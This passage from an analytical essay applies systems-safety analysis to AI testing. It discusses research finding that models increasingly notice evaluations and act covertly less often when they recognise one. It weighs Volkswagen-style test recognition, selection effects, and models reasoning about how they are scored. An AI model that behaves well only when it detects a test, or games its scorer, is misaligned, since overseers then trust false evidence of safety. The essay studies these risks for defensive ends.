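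Their STPA results allow for such an agent only briefly. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked and then condensed, with a second instance of the model, into 35 general types. One type is actively misleading feedback, which they define as false or fabricated signals, so it leaves out true signals that the sender has selected. Their hazard list comes closer, since it includes evaluation criteria, monitoring tools or training data that the evaluated system has influenced. The corresponding constraint requires the laboratory to keep all three independent of that system. An analyst can check this by asking who wrote the tests and with what help, without judging the agent's goals.

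The analysts warn that others working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which still rely on judgement but make it open to inspection. They had no operational data, so they have not confirmed that any of these hazards occurs in practice.

### What the tests have measured

None of these STPA studies measured whether AI systems respond to being assessed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI and published the results in September 2025. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness, measured as the share of cases where the model's reasoning before its answer referred to a possible test, rose from 2% to 20.6%. This measure would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and a mention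 of testing need not affect the answer.

The same study also reported causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of an evaluation and more often when they were not. The researchers were testing a training method meant to reduce covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that some of the apparent improvement came from models recognising the tests. This causal evidence is stronger than the 20.6% because it connects recognition to what the assessor sees.

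A rough calculation shows how this could affect an assessor's process model. It uses the earlier figures of a 10% prior chance that a system is unsafe and a test that errs 5% of the time in each direction, and assumes that an unsafe system also passes every test it recognises. If an unsafe system recognises 2% of tests, one pass lowers the assessor's estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe to about 0.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, one pass lowers the estimate only to about 2.8%. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because the real recognition rate could be higher or lower than the share of written remarks, and an unsafe system need not behave well in every test it recognises.

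### Recognising, shaping and reasoning

The rise in awareness and the change in behaviour are evidence for different things. A system that recognises a test has an entry for "test in progress" in its process model, as Volkswagen's software did. The 20.6% is evidence only that this entry exists, and the entry could exist without changing what the system does.

If the entry does change what the system does, the assessment itself affects the feedback the assessor gets. The causal result supports this for covert behaviour. It doesn't quite show that the feedback is shaped to fit the assessors' criteria, because awareness of a test might make a model more cautious in general, as a driver slows down on seeing a police car without thinking about what the officer will conclude. To check, researchers would have to change what the assessors count as good behaviour, keep everything else the same, and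 see whether behaviour in the tests changes to match.

To reason about the controller's inferences, the system would also need to estimate what the assessor currently believes and how a given answer would change that belief. An agent that studied how a test is scored would come closer, because the scoring rule is how the controller interprets its feedback, the *u* of the Volkswagen notation. But an agent could do this to get a high mark without any idea that a person will read the mark and make a decision. The evidence that Volkswagen reasoned about the regulators' inferences was that its explanations changed as their beliefs changed, while the cars stayed the same. Neither the awareness figures nor the causal result shows that pattern for an AI system.

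### Whether selection alone could explain it

Selection, one of the four sources of misleading reports, could produce much of this without any reasoning. Developers reinforce outputs that score well, so if one way of responding to test-like situations scores slightly better, training makes it more common, just as weeding made the surviving weeds look more like rice. This can happen even if the system has no aim of pleasing anyone and its developers haven't noticed the difference.

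A slight advantage could account for a rise of this size. If training worked in rounds, and reasoning that mentions a test were 5% more likely to survive each round than reasoning that doesn't, the share of reasoning that mentions a test would grow from 2% to 20.6% in about 52 rounds. Real training is much more complicated, and the calculation doesn't show that selection caused the rise in Apollo Research and OpenAI's run, only that a rise of this size doesn't require a system that plans.

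Selection can also leave a gap that nobody chose. If every training example looks like a test, a system that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in tests will get the same scores, so training doesn't favor either. The controllers would then hold the same false belief as in Barrett and colleagues' scenario of concealed goals, even though nothing was concealed.

But selection describes how a disposition arose, not how it works now, so training could select for systems that reason about their scorer because such systems score well. An agent that searched for the scoring rule would fit that possibility better than it would fit the comparison with weeds, which never look for the farmer's rule. But it would also fit a simpler explanation, a learned habit of searching for whatever determines the score.

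Speed of adaptation is one way to tell them apart. Researchers could describe a new scoring rule to a system in writing, without further training, and see whether its behaviour immediately shifts in the direction the rule rewards. Selection on the old rule alone could not produce that shift, though selection for a general ability to use written rules could. Until researchers have run this experiment, an assessor should keep the scoring rule out of the system's reach, because a system that can work out the rule during a test could, unlike the weeds, defeat a new test the first time.
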